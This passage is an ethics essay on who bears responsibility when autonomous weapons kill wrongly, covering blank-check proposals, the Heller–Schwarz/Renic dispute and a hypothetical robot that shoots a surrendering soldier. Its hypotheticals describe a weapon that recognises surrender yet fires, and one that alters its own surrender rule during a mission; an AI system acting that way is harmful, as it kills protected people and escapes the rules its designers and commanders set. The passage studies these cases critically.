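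Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This is fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards, provided that the person knows the risks and is free to refuse. Rank matters because a general can refuse more easily than a lieutenant. Someone who knew they would answer for every mistake would also have a strong reason to insist on better tests.

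But a promise cannot make someone guilty. If a general took every reasonable precaution and the robot failed in a way nobody could have detected, she might have to resign, but she would not be a murderer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds: blame, explaining one's actions to others, answering to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. A promise made in advance could help with all of these except blame. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) opens with a 1961 remark by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, that one can delegate responsibility and still have it. By the same reasoning, a general's promise would not excuse a designer who had hidden a fault.

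Hellström suggests that society could accept responsibility, as it does for road deaths. Nobody goes to prison for setting a speed limit, although a lower one would save lives. The comparison is weak because the people who vote for a speed limit also use the roads, while the people a war robot endangers mostly live in another country and have no say in its use.

### The dispute over Heller's defence

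The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller published a defence of autonomous weapons in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023, and the journal later held a symposium on it. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in May 2025. As they present his view, Heller thinks critics are wrong to treat the machine as if it decided to kill the way a person does. A human programs it and determines what kinds of people and objects it will attack, even though nobody can know each target beforehand. Heller compares this with older practices such as the use of the CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding without knowing who is there.

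Schwarz and Renic deny that programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack. They say the weapons that worry critics most will use artificial intelligence to identify targets from a much broader description than the one a CAPTOR uses. They also argue that soldiers who fire without seeing anyone still understand what it means to kill a person.

Heller is right that a person can be responsible for a general decision, so a government that lays mines is responsible for what they do. But Schwarz and Renic are right that the breadth of the description matters. A designer who specifies "enemy submarine" leaves the machine very little to decide, while one who specifies "hostile person" leaves it nearly everything. Schwarz and Renic's point about what soldiers understand may show that killing by machine is wrong, but it bears less on responsibility, because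 it can still be obvious who is responsible for a wrongful killing.

The dispute is also about results. Heller objects that critics who appeal to duty or dignity would ban these weapons even if they saved civilians, and he describes humans, with their biases, as "the problem, not the solution". Schwarz and Renic answer that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Some of his evidence comes from companies, including a claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects and a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic also describe present systems in which officers approve as many as 80 targets an hour. The officer formally decides on each attack, but someone else sets the pace and should share the blame for mistakes.

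### A soldier with one hand raised

Heller writes that recognising surrender involves little more than recognising objects. Suppose an armed robot is guarding a road when an enemy soldier comes out of a house, drops his rifle and raises one hand, because his other arm is broken. The robot learned to recognise surrender from pictures of people with both hands up, so it shoots him. The law of war forbids attacking someone who is clearly surrendering.

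The designers are at fault if they never tested the robot with wounded people, whom they could easily have expected on a battlefield. If they did test it and warned the army about the weakness, much of the responsibility passes to the army. The case is harder if the robot originally recognised such soldiers but stopped doing so during the mission, after enemy fighters pretended to surrender and then attacked. The designers may not have foreseen this change, but they decided to let a weapon alter its own rule about surrender. They could have made that rule unchangeable, as Arkin's group proposed for its constraints.

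In Sparrow's version, the robot recognises the surrender and shoots anyway. He explains in a footnote that its reasons might come from the weight it gives to objectives, such as damaging enemy morale, that people might well program into a weapon. If so, the designers are much more responsible for the killings than parents are for what their grown-up child does, because they gave the robot a reason to kill prisoners and no rule against doing so.

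The commander's responsibility depends largely on what the tests showed. Suppose the robot correctly recognised 98 out of 100 surrenders, and the commander expects 50 soldiers to surrender to it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The commander can know that a soldier is more likely than not to die, but cannot know which one. Sending the robot there anyway would be reckless if human soldiers could have guarded the road. The commander would have a much better excuse if, according to all the reports, only unmanned vehicles used the road.

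Convicting the commander would be harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but a robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense. Criminal law may therefore have a gap even where the moral blame is clear. Legislators could close it by making it an offence to use such a weapon recklessly.

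The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and can owe compensation even without proof that a particular person meant to kill. It also bought the robot and set the standard for testing it. Beard (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities*, focuses on state accountability for autonomous weapons, though he thinks that responsibility becomes harder to assign to either states or people as the machines grow more autonomous. Compensation is also a limited form of justice, since taxpayers fund it and the officials who approved the robot may keep their jobs.

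The robot caused the death, and the army should withdraw it until engineers have found the fault. Johnson and Noorman suggest building recording equipment into machines so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable. Here, the recording could show whether the robot failed to recognise the raised hand or recognised it and fired anyway, and whether its rule about surrender had changed since the designers last tested it.
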